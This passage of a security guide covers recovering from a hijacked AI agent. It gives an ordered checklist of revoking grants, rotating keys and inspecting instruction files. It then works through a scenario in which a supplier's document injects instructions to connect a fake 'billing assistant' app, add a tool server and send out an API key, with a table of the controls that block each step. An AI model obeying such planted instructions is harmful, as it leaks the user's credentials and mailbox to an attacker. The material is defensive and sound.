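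Stolen keys become easier to detect once the thief uses them. The hijacked agent's actions all come from Ines's machine and her normal session, but when the attacker uses a copied key from elsewhere, the provider may record an unfamiliar address, an odd time or a kind of request that is new for that key. An attacker's app that reads her mail from its own server may leave similar records, but providers expect apps to do that.

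### Recovery in order

Someone who finds a suspicious integration and only changes a password or deletes one file can leave the attacker with other access. The order of the recovery steps also matters because an attacker who still has a working connection can read new keys as soon as the victim creates them.

1. **Stop the agent and take the machine offline.** Closing the window may not be enough, since helper agents and tool servers can keep running. Copy the transcripts, settings and logs before changing anything, and use a different, clean device for the account steps.
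2. **Remove unknown integrations.** On the machine, these include tool servers, chat channels and changed addresses for the model's traffic. In online accounts, they include forwarding rules, webhooks, SSH keys, deploy keys, shared files and new project members. Check projects as well as personal settings.
3. **Revoke app grants and end all sessions.** A password change alone may leave some grants in place, so remove each unknown app from the list of connected apps. Ending sessions makes a stolen cookie useless.
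4. **Replace every key and token that the agent could read.** Create the new key, move the programs that depend on it, and revoke the old one. If someone is already misusing a key, revoke it first and accept that those programs will stop. Check for keys that the attacker may have created with the stolen one.
5. **Inspect instruction files, scheduled tasks and start-up items before restarting the agent.** Look through the agent's memory and add-on skills too.

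Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that, after the Downloads attack, Forever Security advised users to look for unfamiliar instruction files and servers, keep approvals and the sandbox on, and renew tokens if they find signs of an attack.

The fifth step can come last only because the machine is offline and the agent isn't running. On a running machine, a scheduled task like the one in Zenity's demonstration would soon undo any correction to an instruction file. If the user can't take the machine offline, they should look for scheduled tasks first.

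If the attacker ran a program on the machine, as Zenity did, reinstalling the operating system is safer than trying to find every change. The other steps are still necessary, because reinstalling doesn't affect a grant stored by Google or a key on the attacker's computer. Restoring the agent's old settings from a backup without reading them would also be a mistake.

The fourth step takes the most work. Ines may not know which files the agent opened, so it is safest to assume it read everything it could reach. She might need to replace only three credentials if the agent had a separate account and a few narrow tokens, but if it had her full login, she could need to replace every key on the laptop and every password in her mailbox.

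### The supplier's document again

Suppose Ines asked her agent only for a summary, but the passage in the supplier's document has completely fooled the agent. The passage contains instructions to connect a "billing assistant" app to her mailbox, add a tool server to the agent's own settings, and send out an API key from a settings file.

| What the agent tries | What stops it | What the control costs Ines |
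|---|---|---|
| Open the cloud console | A browser profile that isn't signed in there | She has to sign in when she wants help with the console |
| Approve the app | Administrator approval | She may wait a day for an app she really needs |
| Create a new access key | A fresh login with a hardware key | She touches the key each time she creates one |
| Add the tool server | Settings that the agent can't write | She adds new tools herself |
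| Read the API key | A sandbox that hides the file, with a broker for legitimate requests | Someone has to set up the broker, and some programs won't work with it |
| Send the key to an unfamiliar website | A list of permitted destinations | The agent can't open some useful pages |

The agent can still read the document and write a misleading summary. None of these controls checks whether the summary is true, so Ines may follow bad advice in it and create the integration herself.

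The controls overlap for the API key, so the attack fails if either the sandbox or the network list works. They overlap less for the app. If the administrator approves "billing assistant" because the supplier's name sounds familiar, the attacker gets access to the mailbox, and Ines has to notice the app and revoke the grant.

A hijacked agent could still send data out through the mail account. The provider's address has to be on the list of permitted destinations, so the list wouldn't block a message to a stranger. The agent couldn't send the API key this way if the sandbox had hidden it, but it could forward a password that a colleague once emailed to Ines. A confirmation prompt before the agent writes to a new address would let her refuse. The agent doesn't need to send mail to write a summary, so she could give it read-only access to the mailbox and never see that prompt.
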